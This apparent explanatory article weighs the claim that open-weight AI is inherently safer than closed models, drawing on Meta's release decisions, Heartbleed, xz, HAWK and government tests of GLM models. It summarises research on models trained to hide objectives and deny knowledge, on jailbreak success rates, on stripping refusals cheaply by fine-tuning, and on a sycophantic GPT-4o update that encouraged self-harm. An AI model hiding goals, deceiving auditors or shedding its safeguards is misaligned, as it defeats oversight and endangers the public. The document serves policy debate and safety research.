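# The claim that open-source AI is inherently safer than closed models

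## What the claim says and who makes it

The claim that open-source AI is inherently safer than closed AI is part of a dispute over whether developers should publish their models or keep them on their own servers. The claim's best-known advocates are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, his firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. They argue that outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws, and that wide distribution keeps a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. Safety researchers answer that a developer cannot take back a model once it has been copied, and that the people who copied it can remove its protections.

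Ambiguous wording causes some of the disagreement, but not all of it. In AI, "open source" has a strict and a loose meaning, and "safer" can refer to several different comparisons.

### Weights, and who holds them

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using enormous quantities of text and images, until the calculation they define gives useful answers. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls them the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior". Muse Spark Open, a model that Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, which fit into the memory of two linked desktop computers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

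The weights of a closed model stay with its developer. People and programs use the model through an app or a paid interface, while it runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore add two kinds of safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and it can surround the model with filters, monitoring and account bans. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The trained refusals come with the weights, but the person running the model decides whether to add a filter.

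The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Strictly, an open-source AI model is one released with its weights, its code and the information about training data that a person would need to study and modify it. Most models called "open source" fall short of this. Meta's Llama series, which did much to make the phrase common, is only open-weight. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it, according to the Entrepreneur article *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI*. Zuckerberg has continued to use the term loosely, including in the quotations below.

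### How the wording changed

Andreessen made the claim in its strongest form in October 2023, in a submission to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which US senators heard from industry and researchers before drafting AI legislation. He wrote that public scrutiny of open-source code produces a digital landscape that is "inherently secure". In December his partner Martin Casado submitted almost the same passage to a later session. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) described open source as software's version of peer review, in which a vast community finds flaws in the code and fixes them quickly, while flaws in closed systems can go undiscovered for long periods.

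To extend all of that from software to AI, Casado had to address the fact that nobody can read a model's reasoning from its weights the way a programmer reads code. He wrote that recent advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem", but they had not in 2023 and still have not at the end of 2026. The word "inherently" therefore rested on a false premise from the beginning. Casado also made a safety argument that does not depend on that premise. He argued that heavy regulation would leave a few large corporations to dictate the future of AI, and that open models would prevent this.

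Zuckerberg made his version of the claim in July 2024, in an essay published alongside the Llama 3.1 model. He predicted that open-source AI would be "safer than the alternatives". On unintentional harm, he argued that open source "should be significantly safer" because the systems are more transparent (quoted in the newsletter Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*). On deliberate misuse, he expected large institutions running AI at scale to hold smaller bad actors in check. His claim is more modest than Andreessen's because it is a forecast about how open and closed AI will compare overall, which could be right even if it is wrong about particular models.

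The most recent joint statement is even more cautious. On 24 July 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and the Linux Foundation, signed a letter that Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of it concerns competition, cost and customers' control over the technology they buy. On safety, the signatories first acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then argue that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They also write that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", since intruders can breach them,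 users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

In 2023 Andreessen used "inherently" to credit openness with security. In 2026 his firm endorsed a statement that closed models are not inherently secure, which is much easier to defend. Critics can accept that no closed model is inherently safe and still think that the typical closed model is safer than it would be with its weights on the internet.

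The signatories also object to "assuming that closed systems are safer by default", though they do not name anyone who assumes this. The assumption is the opposite of Andreessen's claim, and holds that keeping the weights private is enough to make a model safer. In its "inherent" form it has the same weakness as his claim, since a developer can keep its weights private and still guard them badly, or release a model with faults that no outsider can notice.

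### Three readings of "safer"

These authors are not all comparing the same things. At least three claims go under the one slogan:

- *The any-model reading:* openness by itself makes any given model safer.
- *The usual-case reading:* open models are usually safer than closed ones.
- *The whole-world reading:* a world with open models in it is safer than a world without them, even if some of those models do harm.

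Different evidence bears on each reading. The any-model reading is false if even one model does more harm with its weights public than it would have done behind a company's interface. The usual-case reading can be true despite many such exceptions, but a count of models is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If a thousand small open models are harmless and one very capable open model helps someone cause a catastrophe, open models are still "usually" safe. The whole-world reading depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and on whether the protection that open models bring outweighs that harm.

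One reading of the claim can be true while another is false. For example, publishing a given model could make that model more dangerous, even if a world in which nobody published models would be worse.

Andreessen and Casado are committed to the any-model reading, because if openness inherently makes software secure, every open system must have the benefit. Casado also adopts the whole-world reading when he warns about corporate control. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg applies the usual-case reading to accidents and the whole-world reading to misuse. The signatories of the 2026 letter defend only the whole-world reading, and they hedge it with "may".

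By August 2026 Zuckerberg, too, had shifted most of his argument to "balance of power", which he made the foundation of safety in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words dated 10 August. He granted that "there are risks to releasing capable models" but argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He used the scrutiny argument in only one passage, on cybersecurity, where he wrote that widely deployed open-source systems have proven more secure.

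In this version of the case, Zuckerberg asks the reader to imagine that everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, or a superintelligent defender of their computers ("superintelligent" meaning beyond human ability). These examples require only that everyone can *use* such a system, which a closed model in a free app would allow. The Next Web made the same point in September in *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, noting that the wide distribution he was calling for arrived through a Meta product, with no weights to download. To support open weights as well as wide access, the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that access which a company can withdraw or alter is no real check on that company.

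People often mention effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI developed fast and without central control, alongside this claim. That aim fits the whole-world reading best, but opposing central control is a political position that does not commit anyone to believing a downloadable model is safer.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta has done more than any other American company to spread open weights, so its release decisions are useful evidence of what it believes. On 30 July 2025, a year after the "safer than the alternatives" essay, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the Fortune report *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) interpreted this as a shift that might lead the company to open-source less.

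In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release its weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety as the reason. He told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially biological risk. The site telecomlive.in carried his remarks and wrote in its headline that Wang "admits" Meta's previous AI policy didn't work.

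Meta's own testing supports the same conclusion. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta judged that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm, meaning that the company could not rule out a material contribution to the disaster scenarios in its risk framework. Safeguards brought the rating down to "moderate or lower". Some of these were refusals, which are part of the model. Others were systems to detect persistent malicious use and monitor users' behaviour over time, which Meta can operate only on its own servers.

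Wang's explanation is hard to reconcile with the any-model reading. If publishing weights made every model safer, a finding of high biological risk would have been a reason to publish. Meta may also have had commercial motives for withholding an expensive new model, but the reason Wang gave publicly was that this model was too risky to release openly.

The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July 2026, did not look any safer to open. Meta could not rule out "high risk" in either the chemical-biological or the cybersecurity domain before safeguards were applied, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The company changed direction again on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model of 30 billion weights distilled from Muse (trained on the larger model's outputs). Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, announced in *Meta is back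 with Muse Glimmer* (2026) that the model was released under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive software licence. In his essay of the same day, Zuckerberg said Meta would resume releasing "some" open-source models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, discussed the move in the context of Meta's rivalry with Chinese developers.

Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its stronger model, within a few weeks. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out at the start of September, Meta would not say whether it would open that model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Later that month, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that "it's not that everything we do is open source either".

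Meta released the promised weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch identifies the model as version 1.2 in the title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The licence places some limits on commercial use, so the model is open-weight but not strictly open-source. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations, and that the model met the release thresholds in its framework. Meta published detailed results in a model card, with a full evaluation report to follow.

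The announcement does not explain what had changed since July, when Meta could not rule out that the previous version was high risk without safeguards. The extra training may explain the change. If so, the safety of the release depends on whether those trained-in refusals last when other people can retrain the model. PyTorch, the software project whose tools many developers use to build models, published support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the same day.

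In August, Zuckerberg also announced a formal procedure at Meta, in which independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. A company that believed any model is safer with open weights would not need such a test to decide whether to publish them.

### Commercial interests

Each side would profit from being right. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz describes itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Andreessen was a longtime member of Meta's board when Platformer wrote about the 2024 essay. Meta wants its models to become the industry standard, which would spare it from building on a rival's platform, as it has had to do with Apple's phones. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains customers when more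 organisations run their own models.

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models, and capable free models undercut them. Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) that both companies have lobbied the US government for help against competitors who distill their models on a large scale. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Andreessen Horowitz cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion in 2025.

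## The argument from public scrutiny, and the comparisons with Linux and cryptography

The argument that public scrutiny makes open AI safer has four premises:

1. Outsiders can read what the developer publishes.
2. Reading it reveals its flaws.
3. Someone repairs those flaws.
4. The repair reaches the people who use the product.

All four premises must hold for publication to make anyone safer. If outsiders find a flaw and nobody repairs it, publication has mostly helped attackers. The premise that repairs reach users is weak from the start, because a developer cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

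Advocates defend these premises mainly by analogy. The July 2026 letter published by Nvidia argues that open-source software showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". Andreessen gave a fuller version in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted in *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024). He said that companies used to hide their source code so that attackers could not find its flaws, but the flaws were still there. Anyone who stole the code, for example by paying the cleaners to plug in a USB stick at night, had a complete index of them. He said it was better to publish the code, build it to stay secure when everyone can see it, and let more people look for problems.

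That answer combines the idea from Linux that many readers find more flaws with the idea from cryptography that security should not depend on hiding the design. The second idea could be right even if nobody ever read the design.

### Linux and the "eyeballs" rule

The programmer Eric Raymond drew the idea of public scrutiny from the history of Linux, the operating system that volunteers around the world built together. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. He tested the method by using it to develop fetchmail, an email program, and it worked. The rule covers both finding and fixing bugs because the people reading the code could also rewrite it. But it depends on having enough of those people,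 and Raymond was mostly concerned with ordinary bugs that nobody was trying to hide.

The Heartbleed bug is the best-known case of too few people checking open code. OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts web traffic. On New Year's Eve 2011, a German volunteer submitted an extension containing a mistake that passed review, according to Digital Trends. The mistake let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. It stayed in the public code for about two years, until Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported it on 1 April 2014. Researchers at the company Codenomicon found it independently two days later, and the bug was announced publicly on 7 April.

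The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) that thousands of large companies relied on OpenSSL, but none took the time to review the code after its release. The project had 11 people, most of them volunteers. Casado, however, told the Senate forum that "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" examine each line of open-source code. A defender of Raymond's rule can fairly reply that OpenSSL never had enough eyeballs, and that outsiders did eventually find the bug. The first point also implies that publishing code does not by itself supply the readers.

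Many Linux systems load part of xz, a data compression package, when someone logs in remotely. In 2024, a trusted contributor with the right to change its code planted a backdoor in two versions. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March 2024, before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions. In the report, he said he was not a security researcher.

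Freund's discovery of the backdoor strongly supports letting outsiders investigate, because he needed nobody's permission and could trace a slow login to the responsible files. But he did not find it by reading the code. The attacker had put one part of the backdoor only in the packaged download, not in the public source, and had disguised most of the rest as test data. The attacker had also gained access through the project's open process.

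Two incidents are enough to show that openness does not guarantee security, which refutes the claim that open code is "inherently secure" even for ordinary software. They cannot establish whether open software has fewer flaws than closed software, especially since comparable flaws in closed code may never become public.

### Cryptography and the missing key

The second idea is much older than open-source software. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know the design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is expensive. A key is short, and its users can change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs's principle still requires a secret, but it limits that secret to the key, which is the easiest part to replace.

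Someone who knows how a cipher works still cannot read a message without the key. Published model weights have no equivalent of that key, so anyone who has them can use everything the model is able to do. Trained refusals do not serve as a key, because they do not depend on a secret that legitimate users have and criminals lack.

A closed model's weights are somewhat like a cryptographic key, but a bad one, because every user depends on the same file and replacing it means training a new model. The theft in Andreessen's story about the USB stick is therefore a real worry for closed developers. However, publishing the weights would not solve that problem, because everyone would then have them.

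Kerckhoffs's principle implies that closed developers' filters and monitoring should still work when attackers know how they are designed. A developer could publish those designs and its test results while keeping the weights private. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue similarly that openness about research, methods and evaluations matters, not only openness about weights. Open-weight models have no equivalent of a secret key, but this matters much less for a model that cannot do anything dangerous.

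### HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme that failed in July 2026, shows public scrutiny working under good conditions. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes candidate schemes so that others can try to break them. NIST's Yi-Kai Liu repeated the invitation to test the schemes in December 2025 (Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). When HAWK reached the third round in May 2026, NIST identified its "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge, in a statement that cryptographers discussed in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

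HAWK's security rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would roughly halve the size of the attacker's problem, but they had not found a symmetry that made the attack work. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one, producing an attack that two years of expert review had missed. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

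The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program can recover a key in less than four hours on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). The versions intended for real use remained impractical to break, but their security margin had shrunk so much that the designers would have had to double the parameters, which would have made HAWK uncompetitive. They withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement.

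Public scrutiny delivered most of what its advocates promise in this case. The published design let van Gent and Pulles get most of the way to the attack, and anyone could run the final version to check it. HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later that week (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). But the design had too few readers, even in a field full of experts. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), wrote that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and involved no fundamentally new mathematics, and that too few people study problems like these. AI may relieve that shortage, but the AI in this case was a closed model, so the episode supports publishing cryptographic designs much more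 than publishing AI models.

Outsiders also examined HAWK before anyone depended on it, so withdrawing it disrupted nobody's security. Old copies are harmless because a rejected signature scheme has little use. By contrast, when a developer publishes a model's weights, people can start using the model as soon as outsiders can start examining its internals. To follow NIST's process more closely, a developer would give outsiders time to attack the model first and publish the weights only if it passed.

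### Weights are not readable code

The comparison with software has a more basic problem, which is that people cannot read a model's weights the way they read source code. The xz attacker hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like meaningless data, because reviewers were unlikely to make sense of them, and reviewers are just as unlikely to make sense of any of a model's weights by reading them.

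Open weights provide "only the finished artifact", according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can run on their own computers without seeing the source code. It reserves the comparison with open-source software for models whose code and training data are also public. The desktop comparison is imperfect because people with the weights can fine-tune a model to change its behaviour without understanding how it works, while a finished program is usually much harder to change.

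Access to training data would help outsiders understand models better. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a model that the research institute Ai2 released with its full training data and copies saved at different stages of training. Researchers added new information to the data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the final weights alone.

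In 2023, Andreessen and Casado claimed that recent advances had solved AI's "black box" problem. Their claim is about interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a model is doing from the calculations inside it. If the problem were solved, researchers with the weights should be able to find a hidden behaviour reliably.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 modified versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each version a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time.

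Tools that examined or altered the models' internals helped only sometimes. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. The best tool succeeded 58% of the time without using the model's internals. It had a second AI write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

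Tests that use planted behaviours may overstate how well tools for examining models work, because narrow training can leave traces that make those behaviours easier to find. The black-box problem was still unsolved in 2026, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with naturally occurring ones.

Interpretability is still useful, particularly when a model does not explain itself. In *Pando* (2026), prompting worked at least as well as every internal method when models explained their behaviour faithfully, but some internal methods did better when the explanations were misleading or absent. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to state a user's gender and denied having any information about it, while its internal calculations carried strong signals for "female".

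### What outsiders can do with more access

The best evidence for letting people look inside a model comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader's preferences were mistaken, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

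This is good evidence that deeper access helps, though four teams is a small number. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams used both. An open-weight release usually provides only the weights. Andreessen now seems to share this concern. TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025) summarises an August 2025 interview in which he said that open-weight models without public training data pose a global audit problem, and predicted that developers would start releasing the data as well.

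Weights alone still allow investigations that a chat window does not. The best technique in *AuditBench* required control over the raw text that goes into the model, which anyone running the model has and many commercial services do not offer. Several of the *AuditBench* authors work at Anthropic, a closed developer, but they built it on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that outsiders can also check a developer's claims against what the model does. Methods that researchers develop this way can make closed models safer too, which supports the whole-world reading of the claim.

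Vetted outsiders could get the same access to a closed model, and potentially more. Anthropic did not have to publish its model's weights for the teams in the Marks experiment to study them. A developer could let independent auditors examine the weights, training data and earlier versions on the developer's computers. Sending auditors the files is riskier. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked within a week, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

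The developer usually decides who gets vetted access, what they see and when it ends, and auditors who depend on a company's permission may be reluctant to embarrass it. With open weights, a critic the company dislikes can investigate as freely as anyone else. This is the best remaining reason to prefer publication to private audits, but it would be much weaker if a regulator or another independent body could choose the auditors and guarantee their access.

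### Repairing what outsiders find

Models are harder to repair than software. The OpenSSL developers could fix Heartbleed by changing a few lines of code, and other programmers could read the change to check it. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model to behave better, but because a model has no faulty line to correct, they then have to test whether the problem is gone and whether the new training has caused others. The original developer is often better placed to make the repair because it has the training data and the computers.

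Outsiders can also prompt a fix without having the model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could withdraw the update without asking each user to replace it.

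## The objection that release cannot be undone and safeguards can be removed

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them the way OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Safety researchers' main objection to open release starts from this loss of control.

### What publication does to safeguards

The filters, monitoring and account bans around a closed model depend on requests passing through computers that the developer controls. A bank that runs a downloaded model may add its own filter, but a criminal has no reason to. SecureWorld's *Alert* notes that Z.ai, the Chinese company that released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, has no usage logs for the downloaded copies and no way to influence what people do with them.

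A model's trained refusals are released with its weights, but refusal training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and skills, and leaves them in place. Further training can therefore restore the behaviour the developer suppressed. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, fewer than 100 training examples can be enough to reverse a model's protections.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless examples of helpful answers, and both became more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

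One of those two models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid interface. Closed developers share this weakness whenever they sell fine-tuning, but they can inspect the customer's examples, test the resulting model and refuse to run it.

### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

If a developer finds that its open-weight model is dangerous, it can publish a safer version and ask websites to delete the old one. Neither step affects the copies people have already made, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter conceded.

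Some users of ordinary software never install updates either, but they have more reason to. A server's owner wants to fix a bug like Heartbleed because it exposes the server to attack. An update that strengthens a model's refusals protects other people from the person running the model, so the users whose behaviour the developer most wants to change have the least reason to install it.

A developer can correct excessive caution by releasing a model later, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish too early. If Meta was too cautious when it withheld the first Muse Spark, the result was a delay of some months.

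Users have good reasons to want a model that nobody can take back. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026), who often recommends running models at home, values them because no company can withdraw them, raise their price or quietly change them. He acknowledges that the same property lets people remove a model's refusals. Because release is irreversible, the developer also cannot take the model back from criminals.

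### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

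CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system. The tasks did not mention a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes, similarly reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

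These results show that refusals have a limit even when nobody has tampered with them. A security team testing its own software may ask for the same exploit as an attacker, and the model cannot distinguish them from the request alone. A closed developer can use other information, such as the customer's identity. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

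GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over a model working for someone else. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded. This protection should survive the model's release better than refusals do, because the person running the model wants to keep it. An open-weight model can therefore be quite safe for its users and still be dangerous to other people.

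CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It tested the model only with prompts and did not test versions with the refusals removed.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. The company had trained it to find software vulnerabilities through practice and warned that it was very good at this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners had access. This gave outsiders some time to examine the model before its release, though much less than cryptographers had to examine HAWK.

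A month after the release, researchers at Anthropic published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The range covers three techniques, which the researchers tried 50 times per variant, according to Vonk. One needed only an ordinary prompt and worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of attempts. The others worked 92% and 100% of the time, but they required more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. Claude scored zero on those two because outsiders cannot attempt them. That is an advantage of keeping a model closed, but it does not show that Claude's refusals are stronger. Only the 64% result compares how the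 models respond to the same attack.

Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

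Removing refusals matters only if the model can do something dangerous without them. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, a gap too small to show which model is better. On another set of 100 tasks involving open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.2 on none.

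In a less formal test, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

Vonk points out that Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Anthropic's closed models. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, though the Mythos Preview results are harder for outsiders to check.

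CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, and Vonk compares the two. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench and 9.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 100% and 44.4% for the best US model.

These gaps look much larger than Anthropic's, partly because the two organisations scored the tests differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in individual attempts. The comparison models also seem to differ. CAISI's July report gave Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, so a score of 100% two months later probably belongs to a newer model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The two sets of findings are therefore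 fairly consistent. GLM-5.3 roughly matched the restricted Mythos Preview, and the best US models had improved since the spring.

The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest openly available model it had tested, but that it carried out attacks unreliably. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

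### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that it isn't there to recover if someone removes the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

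They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. That made them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods, which are applied after the main training. It is also far more training than the 100 examples that can undo a refusal.

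Filtering does not help when the attacker already has the missing information. The filtered models could still use dangerous material when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker could get around the filtering by connecting such a model to a search tool or giving it a set of papers. Filtering may still stop a novice who does not know what to look for. The filtered models were also small; GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about 46 times as many. A larger model might be better at working out the missing facts from what remains, which these experiments cannot rule out.

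Hacking would be harder to filter out of the training text than biology, because writing an exploit draws on the same programming knowledge as writing and repairing software. Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 some of its ability through practice, which such a filter would not have prevented. A developer could leave out that practice, but the model's general programming ability would still help attackers.

Until such methods work for the most capable models, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should look mainly at what it can do without its refusals. By that standard, the pre-safeguard rating was the most important one in Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1.

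### Jailbreaks and theft of closed models

Advocates of open models reply that closed models are not secure either, and they are right. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested, though its experts took far longer to break some systems than others. Anthropic's result of zero therefore means that some simple attacks failed, and a skilled attacker with more time might have succeeded.

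The developer of a closed model can see a jailbreak in its logs, ban the account and change the filter for everyone at once. The attacker then has to find another method and risks losing access again. But someone who removes the refusals from downloaded weights only has to succeed once, and can then share the altered model with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

Theft removes most of this advantage. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and remove its refusals. The developer cannot patch the stolen copy. If the thief posts it online, the result is much the same as an open release, except that honest users have less warning and no licence.

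The possibility of theft reduces the safety benefit of keeping weights private but does not eliminate it. If a closed model has a 20% chance of being stolen while it is still unusually dangerous, publishing the weights raises the chance of uncontrolled copies from 20% to 100%. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights might keep them to itself, whereas publication gives them to ordinary criminals as well. The theft argument is much stronger against a developer that has poor security or leaves a model unprotected because it relies on secrecy.

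### Marginal risk

A more direct reply is to accept that people can remove safeguards but question how much harm that adds. In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point should be whether a model can help someone do more harm than a search engine can. If a model only repeats what a search would find in a few minutes, removing its refusals helps a criminal very little.

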